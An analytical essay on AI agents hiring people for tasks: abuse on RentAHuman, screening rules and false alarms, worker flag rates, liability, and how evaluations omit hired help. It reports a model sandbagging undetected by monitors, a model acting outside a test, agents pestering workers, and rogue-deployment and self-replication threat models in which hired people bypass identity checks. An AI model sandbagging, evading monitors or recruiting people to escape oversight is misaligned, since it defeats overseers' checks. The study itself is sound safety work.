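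| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning the library |
| Social-media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assisting with a one-time password |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a paid link |

The paper's abstract says that all six kinds of abuse were available for a median of $25 per worker, but $25 is the median across all posts. Four of the six kinds, which account for 30 of the posts, have medians of $13 or less.

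The labels also cover much more than obvious abuse. The coders marked the soft-drink delivery and the library calls as relevant to security, so they might well have marked the 200-shop job too. A count of these labels therefore measures how many posts resemble a step in an attack, but it doesn't show whether the requesters meant harm.

The coders' agreement was probably lower than reported as well. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

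κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of posts on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. They disagreed on 24 of the 303 posts, so pₒ is 0.92. If each coder marked about 17% of posts as relevant, pₑ is 0.72 and kappa is about 0.72, which is still decent agreement but below the reported 0.86. With 24 disagreements, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.84, however many posts they marked as relevant.

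### Seven screening rules

Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple rules that a marketplace could use to screen posts:

| What the rule looks for | Posts flagged |
|---|---|
| Requests to create accounts | 8 |
| Shared login details | 4 |
| Contact or payment outside the site | 18 |
| Login codes | 1 |
| Confidentiality or impersonation | 2 |
| Many places at low pay | 35 |
| Paid follows on social media | 5 |
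| At least one of these | 52 |

Of the 52 flagged posts, the coders had marked 51 as relevant to security. The one false alarm came from the rule about posts offering many places at low pay. The rules, a list of keywords and thresholds, also caught every post the coders had marked, giving a detection rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of about 0.4%.

The test overstates how well the rules work because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labelling the posts and then tried them on the same posts. The labels could have influenced the rules, since anyone who had just read 303 posts would have known which words the bad ones contained. They argue that finishing the labels first avoided circularity, but it only stopped the rules from influencing most of the labels. Two labels became final only after the rules had flagged the posts and the coders had looked again. Counting those two as false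 alarms would raise the total from one to three. The count also leaves out obvious tests and spam.

The totals don't match either. The rules supposedly caught 51 posts, but the six classes contain only 35, and may contain only 33 different ones because two posts belonged to two classes. At least 16 posts therefore have no class, and the paper doesn't explain why. It is also unclear which of the seven rules would catch a request for one cold drink in Barcelona.

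*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), a later study, compared keyword rules with labels from people who had not seen what the rules matched. Its rules looked for the kinds of proof that RentAHuman posts demand, not for abuse. They found 89% of the posts that asked for photos, but a third of their matches were wrong. They found only 10.4% of the posts that asked workers to prove their identity, probably because requesters can phrase that demand in many ways. Requests for abuse can vary just as much, especially once requesters know the rules. A fair test of the seven abuse rules would apply them unchanged to posts from a later month and compare their matches with labels from people who had not seen those matches.

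### Posts from May 2026

YeckehZaare collected 981 posts on 31 May, 980 from RentAHuman and one from Human Pages, a competing site. A third site had no jobs. Removing adverts and other posts that did not offer a task left 779. Two coders read every post, and a third person settled their disagreements.

Nearly half the tasks (48.5%) required action in the physical world. Photos were the proof for 37.1%, and 30.9% required proof of identity, but only 10.7% required proof of location. By contrast, Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* says that verified photos or location data trigger payment on the site. For about a third of the posts (263), the coders found no specified proof or only a request for a brief written acknowledgement. Some of these requesters may have agreed on proof later in private messages. Those who did not had little chance of catching a worker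 who faked the job.

By May the site was labelling some requesters as agents or bots:

| What the post asked for | Agent or bot (72 posts) | Human (676 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical action | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| Photo | 56.9% | 35.1% |
| Repeated checks | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Proof of location | 2.8% | 11.7% |

The records are weak evidence that AI requesters monitor their workers more closely than human requesters do. The 72 posts came from only 20 names, and one name accounted for half of them. Without that name, the figure for repeated checks falls from 38.9% to 8.3%, below the human figure. The labels come from the requesters or the platform, and nobody has verified them. The kinds of work also differed, since 30 of the 72 posts were for research fieldwork, which often means going somewhere and recording what is there.

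The requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779 posts. A requester might cancel because no suitable worker applied, because they lost interest or because the brief was wrong. The February study found a much lower share of cancelled posts, but the two samples came from different kinds of searches, so they don't show that cancellations rose.

### Reporters looking for work

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, spent two days on the site soon after it opened. He asked for $20 an hour, well below the default of $50, and received no offers, according to Futurism's *Boss Moves*. He still received none after cutting his rate to $5, so price was probably not the obstacle.

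Rogers then applied for jobs himself. He got no reply about one that paid $10 for listening to a podcast and tweeting about it. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office on behalf of an AI startup. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that when he hesitated, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours and an email. To keep a hesitant worker, an agent has to find out whether the problem is the pay, the instructions or the purpose of the job, and it can't do that by sending the same reminder ten times. According to its documentation, the site now limits emails about new messages to one every four hours per person.

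Rogers earned nothing in the two days. Landes describes another early job, a $40 parcel pickup that had 30 applicants but had still not been done. These cases come from the site's first weeks, when curious people may have far outnumbered serious requesters, but they fit the February figures, in which many people applied and almost nobody was hired.

### From a post to finished work

A tester can learn something about how well agents specify tasks from the posts alone, by counting how many of the facts a worker needs are in each post. Volunteers could also describe each task in their own words after reading the post, which would expose ambiguities like the library's "exact hours".

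Comparing AI requesters with human ones is harder, because the posts don't show who wrote them. A person may paste a chatbot's text into the web page, and an agent may send a brief that a person wrote. Later instructions may also appear only in private messages. The tester would need posts whose authors are known, such as those written by agents and people hired for the test.

The posts contain even less information about verification and integration. A "completed" label does not show what the worker submitted, whether the agent checked it or how the agent used it. An unfilled place doesn't show that the agent couldn't hire anyone, since it may have given up on a job that a more persistent requester could have filled. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* reports that the company has used its marketplace to collect data for robotics firms and help run an AI-managed laundromat, but gives no success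 rates.

The platform's private records could fill some of these gaps. For each place, the platform could report whether the requester had funded the job, accepted a worker, received a submission, approved it or let the deadline pass, and whether there was a dispute. That would show how many funded jobs ended in payment but not how many were done well, because an agent that pays for a convincing fake leaves the same payment record as one that pays for an honest visit. To tell them apart, a tester would have to send someone else to check a random sample of the finished jobs.

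## Whether workers and platforms notice suspicious requests

Posts that look abusive can still attract many workers. On RentAHuman in February 2026, a post that paid for creating email accounts in bulk drew 87 applications, and one that asked for help with login codes drew 79, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. The median post drew 29. These counts leave out anyone who noticed the problem and did not apply.

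In the 200-shop job, a worker might realise that an AI posted the task. They might also see that the task itself is improper, for example because it asks for a photo of the lock as well as the opening hours. Or they might work out that an ordinary request for opening hours will help a burglar. Being good at noticing one of these things doesn't make someone good at noticing the others.

The flag rate is the share of suspicious requests that a worker or platform questions, refuses or reports. It means little unless compared with the share of ordinary requests that get the same treatment.

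### Recognising an AI requester

People often can't tell an AI from a person in a short conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, knowing that one was an AI, then had to say which was the human. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a character. Someone reading a $5 task has less reason than these participants to wonder whether an AI wrote it, and less text to judge from, although the TaskRabbit worker did ask.

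It is also unclear how much people change their behaviour when they know they are dealing with an AI. In an experiment by Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, groups of three people and a simple program played a game about sharing money. The researchers told some groups that the program was a person and others that it was an AI. Among 236 participants, the label made no detectable difference to how much people contributed, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 5 tokens out of 100.

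Players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the supposed AI had done. A worker, by contrast, deals directly with the requester. Mutzner and colleagues cite earlier research in which people cooperated less with AI partners than with human ones. The supposed AI was also a teammate and gave no orders. There seems to be no published experiment in which workers received the same paid job from a human and an AI requester, so nobody knows whether an AI label makes workers more suspicious.

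### What workers accept for money

The evidence is better for requests that are questionable in themselves. In 2010 Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *It's All About The Benjamins*, offered Mechanical Turk workers money to download an unknown program and run it for an hour. The program was harmless, but workers had no way of knowing that. They saw a consent form for a research study, but the download came from a website with no visible link to a university. The researchers raised the pay each week:

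| Pay | People who viewed the task | Share who ran the program | Fake payment codes among those submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 22% | 47% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 22% | 28% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 20% | 25% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 36% | 13% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 43% | 15% |

Better pay made workers more willing to take the risk, and those who took it cheated less. Good pay therefore helps a requester with a bad purpose in the same way as it helps an honest one.

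About 70% of those who answered a later survey understood that running unknown programs from Mechanical Turk was dangerous, yet all of them had run this one. People who were paid at least 50 cents rated the danger higher than those who were paid less, which suggests that higher pay drew in more cautious workers. For half of the downloads, the program asked for full control of the computer, which triggers a warning in newer versions of Windows, but the warning made no significant difference.

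The table doesn't establish a flag rate of 57% at $1, because some people who didn't run the program may have been busy or uninterested. At one cent, the pay alone would put most people off. The price also rose over the weeks, so part of the increase in participation could come from the task's growing reputation.

In a similar experiment, *Putting Out a HIT* (Kanich, Checkoway and Mowery) offered workers a bonus of 1 to 15 cents for running a small script, and 38% of those who completed the main task took it. That figure excludes people who looked at the task and left, and workers could read the script before running it. In both experiments the risk fell mainly on the worker's own computer, so the results may not apply to tasks that harm somebody else.

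Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2014) came closer to that in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems*. They posted two Mechanical Turk tasks under different names, each paying five cents. The first task sent workers to the second, which asked them to type out the text in a picture. In some versions, workers then had to bring the text back to the first task. The pictures included a drawing of a credit card with an obviously false number and a photo of a realistic but fake card.

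| What the worker had to do after the second task | Share who came back and finished |
|---|---|
| Click "done" | 73.8% |
| Hand over the text from the obviously false card | 62.1% |
| Hand over the text from the real-looking card | 32.8% |

The two card versions differ mainly in how harmful the request looks, so this is the best model for a test of AI requesters. About two-thirds of workers did not finish the suspicious version, but 38% did not finish the innocent one either. The suspicious picture therefore accounts for a drop of 29 percentage points, or nearly half of the workers who would otherwise have finished. This drop is not quite a flag rate, because most workers who quit leave no message, and a platform cannot tell whether they were worried or bored.

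Lasecki and colleagues' follow-up, *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (2015), again found that about a third of workers would hand over potentially sensitive information, and that raising the pay doubled that share. By contrast, workers surveyed by Harris and Srinivasan in *Crowdsourcing and Ethics* said they were reluctant to do unethical tasks. The groups of workers may have differed, but a tester should be wary of asking people what they would do instead of giving them the task.

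### Tasks that look harmless

Lasecki and colleagues also tested whether workers would spoil another requester's results. They showed people a hard-to-read handwritten word, "fun", and told them to enter "sun". About 75% finished, the same as without the instruction, and "sun" became the most common answer. Without the instruction, most people had guessed "gun". When the word was plainly "length", significantly fewer finished, and only 28% of those who saw it typed "sun". The others typed the correct word, so a test that counts only refusals and reports would miss some workers who resisted.

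People seem to object when they can see that something is wrong, but a worker who sees one small part of a project may have nothing to object to. In a JURIST commentary, a lawyer describes errands that each look ordinary but together would reveal someone's daily routine. If a tourist guide and a burglar both ask workers for a bakery's opening hours, and the wording, pay and account look identical, workers will on average flag both requests equally often, however alert they are.

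Detection here has to come from someone who sees more than a single worker does, such as a platform that can look at all of an account's posts together. Training workers to be more careful would not help. To measure whether the wider view improves detection, a tester can give reviewers either single posts or all the posts from one account, and compare their flag rates and false alarms. The test would include harmless accounts that also post many similar errands.

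### One flag among twenty workers

It is tempting to assume that a large project will give itself away because somebody will notice. If each of 20 workers independently flags a harmful project with probability 5%, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The assumption that workers flag requests independently is weak, because they read the same brief and a warning sign is usually visible to all of them or to none. Suppose that one harmful project in ten contains an obvious sign, which each worker has a 50% chance of flagging, and the other nine contain nothing unusual. The average worker still flags 5% of the projects, but the chance that at least one worker flags a given project falls to about 10%, and hiring more workers would barely raise it.

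Workers also discuss tasks on forums, which Christin and colleagues read during their experiment. People there rated the task as legitimate because the pay arrived on time and antivirus software didn't flag the program. Neither fact showed that the program was safe, but workers who trusted the rating would have been less likely to object. Forums can also spread warnings, so one worker's suspicion might protect the other 19.

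Flags may not help much if workers also flag innocent projects. If each worker has a 1% chance of flagging an innocent project, then 18% of innocent projects with 20 workers will get at least one flag. If one project in 500 is harmful, fewer than 1% of the flagged projects will be harmful, even if workers' decisions to flag are fully independent. A platform could wait for several flags or read the reasons workers give, but more of the work would get done while it waited.

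### Why most alarms are false

Platforms face the same problem when they screen posts automatically. Suppose 1 request in 500 is harmful, and a filter flags 80% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 | 160 |
| Harmless | 99,800 | 998 |

Only 160 of the 1,158 alarms (14%) are correct. A platform that automatically banned everyone it flagged would ban about six honest requesters for each harmful one. It could instead have people review the alarms. If reviewers confirm 90% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 74% of the confirmed alarms are correct. The platform then catches 72% of harmful requests instead of 80%, and the reviews take about 58 hours at three minutes per alarm.

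The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. In *Dirty Jobs*, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues read 2,000 randomly chosen jobs posted on Freelancer.com between 2004 and 2011 and classed 29.2% as abusive. If that share of requests were harmful, 97% of the same filter's alarms would be right. However, more than half of the abuse labels were for search-engine optimisation, such as writing articles to raise a website's ranking, which is very different from helping a burglar.

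This is another reason for caution about the seven screening rules for RentAHuman, which the researchers tested on posts with a high share of suspicious requests. If 1 post in 500 were harmful, only about a third of the posts flagged would be harmful, even if the rules caught every harmful post and flagged just 0.4% of the others.

Motoyama and colleagues also posted 15 jobs of their own, representing common kinds of abuse, and received 228 bids. The site cancelled one job, a platform flag rate of about 7% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 32%). They did not post matching harmless jobs, so the site's false alarm rate is unknown. The workers' flag rate can't be calculated from the bids, because nobody counted the people who saw a job and decided not to bid.

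Platforms have better ways to find harmful posts than keyword lists. *Topic Modeling of Freelance Job Postings to Monitor Web Service Abuse* (Kim, Motoyama and colleagues, 2011) used software that groups posts by the words that tend to occur together, and concluded that it could find abusive jobs with little human effort. Current language models can also interpret words in the context of the whole brief. A fair comparison of these methods would test them on new posts with a realistic share of harmful ones, and report how many honest requesters each method blocks.

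### What platforms require

Platforms sometimes do little to check requesters' identities. In 2011 Freelancer asked them only for a valid email address. RentAHuman now asks agents for little more, though nearly a third of the tasks in the May sample required workers to prove their own identity. With Upwork's connection for AI assistants, the platform at least has a customer it can contact if something goes wrong.

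Mechanical Turk, Upwork and RentAHuman all allow some automated posting, so a ban on it would block ordinary business as well as abuse. A ban would also be hard to enforce against an agent that uses a web browser.

Disclosure is less reliable. Even after RentAHuman began labelling some requesters as agents or bots, YeckehZaare found names that appeared with both this label and the human label. Either different requesters shared a name or the labels were inconsistent, and workers can't tell which. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* recommends mandatory disclosure, warnings on risky types of task, and a rule against closing a job without paying or formally rejecting the people who applied. The Windows warning had no effect, so platforms should test their warnings before relying on them.

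A platform may not enforce its written rules. Kanich and colleagues made their script optional because Mechanical Turk's policies forbade requesters from requiring workers to run programs. Some months earlier, Christin and colleagues had posted a task that did require workers to run a program, and it stayed up through five weekly rounds. The policy may have changed in between, but a comparison of platforms should cover what happens to test posts as well as the written terms.

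### Who is responsible when the worker did not know

Criminal liability usually depends on what a person knew or intended. Under the innocent agent principle, someone who uses an unknowing person to commit a crime is responsible as if they had committed it themselves. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, which mainly discusses English law, concludes that a hired worker's liability will probably depend on what they knew. A worker who honestly believed they were recording opening hours for a tourist guide would usually lack the guilty mind that a serious crime requires.

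Finding anyone else to hold responsible is harder. If a human user planned the burglary and had an agent hire the workers, the user had the intent. But if the user asked for something legal and the agent chose a criminal way to achieve it, the worker did not know about the crime, the user did not intend it, and the law does not treat the AI as a person who can be guilty. English law can punish someone for encouraging or assisting a crime, sometimes for only a few words, but that also requires intent.

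*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes filling this gap partly with strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, for users and workers who take commonly known risks. That would give people a reason to refuse obviously dubious jobs, but it could also punish a worker who knew no more than an honest one, unless the law defined those risks narrowly.

Many workers will suspect that a job is illegal without knowing it is. Some crimes require only recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway. A worker who writes "is this legal?" and then finishes the job has left evidence of suspicion. Workers may ask fewer questions if they fear the questions will count against them, so platforms should make it easy to stop and report a job without a penalty. The JURIST commentary adds that a worker with a civil claim for non-payment may not know whether to pursue the agent's developer,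 the account's owner or the platform.

### A test with matched requests

A sound test would give workers pairs of requests that are identical except for the details that make one suspicious. For the shop job, the ordinary request would be for a photo of the opening hours, and the suspicious one would add a close-up of the lock and the time the last employee leaves. The tester would get the shopkeepers' permission, keep the photos private and have an ethics board approve the plan.

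Each version comes from either a human or an AI requester, and the tester assigns workers at random. To measure the effect of labeling the requester as a human or an AI, the tester should keep the text and pay identical and change only the label. To measure the effect of everything an AI does differently, the tester should have the human and the AI each write their own brief and answer workers' questions. Another group should receive the AI's requests without the label, to separate the effect of knowing the requester is an AI from the effect of its writing.

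The tester should record several reactions separately:

- **Questions:** the worker asks about the purpose or about who is hiring.
- **Refusals:** the worker declines and gives a reason connected with the request.
- **Reports:** the worker tells the platform or someone else who could act.
- **Partial compliance:** the worker sends the opening hours but leaves out the lock.
- **Silent exits:** the worker leaves without a reason, which counts only through the difference between the two versions.

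A field experiment listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2021) similarly uses separate measures. It records whether workers accept a task that involves falsifying a graph of Covid-19 deaths, and then how far their numbers depart from the real ones. A separate survey measures whether people consider the task morally acceptable. The survey is useful because a low flag rate could mean either that workers ignored the problem or that they didn't see one.

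Counting false alarms can change the conclusion. Suppose the test produced these results:

| Requester | Suspicious requests flagged | Ordinary requests flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| AI, with a label | 45% | 25% | 20 points |

Workers flag more of the AI's suspicious requests, but they also flag many more of its ordinary ones. They have become warier of AI without getting better at telling the two apart. About 160 workers per version would be enough to detect the rise from 30% to 45%. Showing that the gap of 25 points differs from the gap of 20 would take more than 2,000 per version, so a small test could not settle that question.

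The debriefing should begin with an open question, such as whether anything about the job seemed unusual, before it mentions AI or crime. A more direct question can create doubts. Mutzner and colleagues asked participants directly whether they had ever doubted the description of their group, and 18.6% said yes. That figure combines participants who had been told the truth about the program with those who had not, so it is neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. The tester should ask everyone the same questions, report each group's answers separately, and use dated messages to check whether any suspicion arose before the work or only afterwards.

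Workers may also discuss the job with each other during the test. The tester can ask about this at the end, and start with a small group so that the first answers come from people who have not read about the job. The tester should not plant posts on workers' forums to see how warnings spread. Turkopticon, a site where workers review requesters, asks researchers to talk to the administrators instead of experimenting on forums, because forums depend on trust among members.

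## How official capability evaluations treat hired human help

AI companies, government institutes and outside evaluators test new models for dangerous abilities, and companies use the results to help decide how to release the models. These evaluations mostly measure what a model can do without hired help. The published descriptions of the main ones mention hiring people only in passing and give no score for how well an agent does it. Treating the results as limits on what a model can do therefore assumes that paid workers would not change them.

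### The 2023 replication tests

After the TaskRabbit run, ARC Evals ran a more formal set of tests. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports how four agents built from GPT-4 and Claude performed on 12 tasks. The tasks were meant to measure how close the agents were to replicating without human help, which would involve earning money, buying computing power and installing copies of themselves. They ranged from finding a password in a file to setting up a Bitcoin wallet and stealing a student's login details with a fake email.

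Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks easier than replication, so an agent that could replicate should pass most of them. The agents succeeded in 9 of the 48 attempts, and all 9 successes were on the same four tasks. The researchers concluded that the agents were far from being able to replicate.

One task asked agents to count the dogs in a picture, and the researchers expected a successful agent either to find image-recognition software or to hire people to do the counting. All four agents failed, for example by repeatedly running the same broken script, and the short accounts of their failures mention no attempt to hire anyone. It is also unclear whether an agent could have hired anyone, because the overseers generally intercepted messages to real people.

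The overseers overruled refusals, corrected faulty tools and played the people the agent contacted. In one run of the fake-email task, they overruled ten refusals, about 6% of the agent's actions. They did not help an agent that was stuck, whereas in the TaskRabbit run a researcher gave GPT-4 a hint. Withholding hints makes sense for measuring what a model can do alone, but outside a test, a stuck agent with money can pay someone for one. A delegation test should therefore forbid free help from the tester, allow help that the agent finds and pays for, and count the cost.

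Three of the four agents could also hand work to fresh copies of the model. The agents' messages often left out crucial details such as login information, apparently because the agents did not account for what the copies couldn't see. Kinniment and colleagues described this failure of specification but did not score it.

### What current evaluations measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced RepliBench in 2025 as a set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers 11 of those tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on them less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

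RepliBench tests whether a model can pass the identity checks that financial services require. A model that fails might pay a person to open the account, much as GPT-4 did with 2Captcha, so a low score could understate what an agent with money can do. The tasks are also simplified versions of the real ones, which means a high score could overstate the agent's abilities. Models did worst at the later steps, such as keeping their copies running. Hired help would be harder to use for these steps because the agent would need a skilled person and have to trust them with access.

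AISI comes closer to scoring specification in its biology tests, in which models write step-by-step laboratory instructions. An AI judge scores each set from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means at least one essential part is missing. AISI then had some instructions tried in a real laboratory. These tests show whether the instructions can work, but not whether a hired stranger would follow them or whether the model would notice faked results.

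METR studies a different danger, a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models. The report concluded that these models could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the evidence included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own systems. A person hired outside the company could help such a deployment by renting servers for the agents.

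Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers two threats under autonomy: a model that misuses access it already has and a model that automates research. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model because its older research tests had become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, describes five tests of whether a model can improve AI systems. In one, the agent gets a graphics chip, internet access and five hours to improve an existing model, but the listed resources do not include money for workers.

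| Evaluation | Can the agent hire people? | Is delegation scored? | Assumption if the result is read as a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | Accepted for one task | No | Paid help would not rescue a stuck agent |
| RepliBench | Not described | No | Nobody passes an identity check for the agent |
| METR, 2026 | Not described | No | Outsiders would add little to what internal agents can do |
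| Anthropic, September 2026 | Not described | Only in tests with other AI agents | Hired researchers do not count as automation |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Not described | No | Hired researchers do not count as automation |

The assumption in the last two rows is reasonable. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up progress. A model that hired researchers would not have replaced them.

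Evaluations cannot leave out hiring as easily when the harm requires physical work. OpenAI's biological threat models list autonomous agents as possible attackers, alongside individuals and states. An agent cannot handle laboratory equipment without people or robots, so its ability to manage people could determine whether the threat is realistic. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes made laboratory plans that ignored stated limits on space and staff. This is a failure of decomposition, but Anthropic reports it as an expert judgement rather than a score.

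### What an inability argument needs from a delegation score

In an inability argument, a low delegation score would support the claim that the model cannot make up for a missing skill by hiring people, but only if the model had a fair chance to succeed.

The model first needs good prompts and software. AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside software raised success on a programming benchmark by almost 40% over the best model with minimal software. To hire people, an agent would also need a funded account, a record of past workers and reminders of its own rules, since Luna stopped applying its handbook when nothing prompted it to look.

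An evaluation also measures capability only if the model is trying to do well. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on tests deliberately, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests and found no model reasoning about doing badly on purpose, though its monitor could have missed some cases.

In a delegation test, realistic workers matter as much as the tools the model is given. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign, and the model scored within the range for a higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. A low delegation score from a test with simulated workers may be inconclusive for the same reason.

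Even when an agent fails a fair test, outside help may easily fix the problem. Suppose an agent completes 5% of its shop projects by itself but 60% when an expert writes the instructions. The claim that the agent can't do this work then holds only if nobody gives it a good template, which a malicious user could easily do. The claim is stronger if the agent still fails when an expert takes over any one stage. Integration is probably the easiest stage to replace, since ordinary software can merge tidy reports. Verification is harder to outsource, because the agent then has to judge whether the checker is honest.

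The number of attempts matters too. If an agent fails at all of its projects, the highest success rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

where n is the number of projects.

| Failures in a row | Success rate could still be as high as | Workers' pay at $1,000 a project |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $10,000 |
| 59 | 5% | $59,000 |
| 299 | 1% | $299,000 |

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many times the agent can try. An agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

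A high score shows that the model can manage people, but success at collecting opening hours does not show that it would succeed at a project workers object to. In the Mechanical Turk experiment with pictures of credit cards, workers were about half as likely to finish when the card looked real, so an agent would have to approach nearly twice as many people for each finished task. That would make a harmful project slower and more expensive, and each extra worker might report it. An agent that can hide the project's purpose avoids some of these problems, so the developer would need to measure how often workers flag tasks as well as how well the agent delegates.

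### Why tests with real workers are rare

A realistic test may have to deceive people, at least for a while, because workers who know they are helping to test an AI may be more careful, suspicious or forgiving than usual. In the fake-email task, the student whose login details the agent was trying to steal had agreed to take part. Overseers intercepted the emails and made up the student's replies. This protected the student but prevented the test from showing how a real target would respond.

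Workers could instead give general consent in advance by joining a pool for a month, knowing that some jobs will come from an AI and some will be tests, but not which ones. The tester would explain everything afterwards and let people withdraw their data. These workers would probably be warier than most, so the pool would also need ordinary jobs from human requesters for comparison.

The agent being tested may also offer too little pay or reject good work. Anthropic says it hires data workers only through platforms that share its commitment to fair pay and safe working conditions. A model that sets its own rates could break that kind of commitment without anyone at the company intending it. A minimum rate would protect workers but hide how little the agent would have offered. Wrongful rejections are cheap to correct after the test. In the shop example, the agent wrongly rejects 16 honest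 reports, and paying those workers would cost $80. The tester should not announce these payments beforehand, because workers might behave differently if they expected someone to correct the agent's decisions.

Longer jobs also need a legal employer, as the shop in San Francisco did. The tester then takes on an employer's duties, and somebody may lose their job when the test stops. One-off errands are therefore easier to test than management over several months, but they don't reveal failures such as an agent forgetting a warning from six weeks earlier.

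A test can affect people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, during a cyber test at AISI, a model acted against a real software project outside the test. AISI has since changed the security of its evaluations. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, sent Anthropic a follow-up letter about three incidents in the company's own tests, asking whether it had told the people affected and how a model had tried to obtain money. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, so serious incidents may be rare. But a hiring test gives the model money to spend and sends the model's instructions to outsiders in every run.

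One safeguard is to have a person approve each message before it goes out, as Kinniment and colleagues did for many actions with outside effects. The reviewer would be allowed to block harmful messages but not to improve bad ones. The tester would publish the number of blocked messages, because an agent that succeeds only after ten are blocked is not safe to run unsupervised.

### Is a separate test worth its cost?

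One view is that general tests already cover most of what matters, because managing a project and finishing a long task alone both take planning, clear writing and persistence. METR seems to have reasoned similarly about replication. According to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR gave low priority to a separate replication threshold and concentrated on general autonomy and adaptability. By June 2026, agents could complete programming projects that would take people weeks, so a developer might assume that such a model can also write a decent brief.

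Some evidence suggests that doing work and checking it depend on the same skills. The Center for AI Safety had AI judges grade AI agents' work on freelance projects. The center explains in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that judging the work properly requires opening the files in professional software and using it competently, which is also what the AI workers found hardest. A model that gets better at the work may therefore get better at checking it.

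However, a general score is not enough. The same judges ranked the models almost correctly but rated GPT-5.5's work nearly three times too highly, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A requester that overrated work this much would pay for a lot of bad work.

Long-task tests also tend to give clearer feedback than hired workers, whose feedback is slow, costs money and may be false. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and found it especially strong at tasks with a clear measure of success and plenty of objective feedback. It did worse than experts on open-ended research and conceptual arguments. GPT-5's large drop in accuracy when it had to delegate is another reason not to infer skill at delegating from skill at long tasks.

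The general scores also have problems. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* describes how much one model's result depended on the scoring method. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's long-task benchmark is very weak evidence for sweeping predictions about AI. Long-task scores may still predict how well a model delegates, but a developer needs evidence before using them that way.

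Researchers could test the prediction directly by running 12 models on 20 small shop jobs each, which would cost $24,000 in workers' pay at $100 a job. Newer models would probably do better on both kinds of test, so a high correlation across several generations would reveal little. Researchers would learn more by comparing models with similar long-task scores to see whether their delegation scores still differ. With only 12 models, if the measured correlation were 0.8, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

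A developer could also begin with a cheaper test that deceives nobody. *Cyborg evals*, a forum post, proposes comparing a model alone with the same model working with a person, and describes such studies as relatively easy and cheap. To argue that an agent lacks a capability, the developer would use a skilled, willing helper who knows about the test and does whatever the agent asks, but volunteers no ideas. If the agent still fails, it would probably also fail with strangers, who might misunderstand or cheat, unless one of them offered advice that the helper had to withhold. If it succeeds, the developer has to drop the inability claim or pay for a test with realistic workers.
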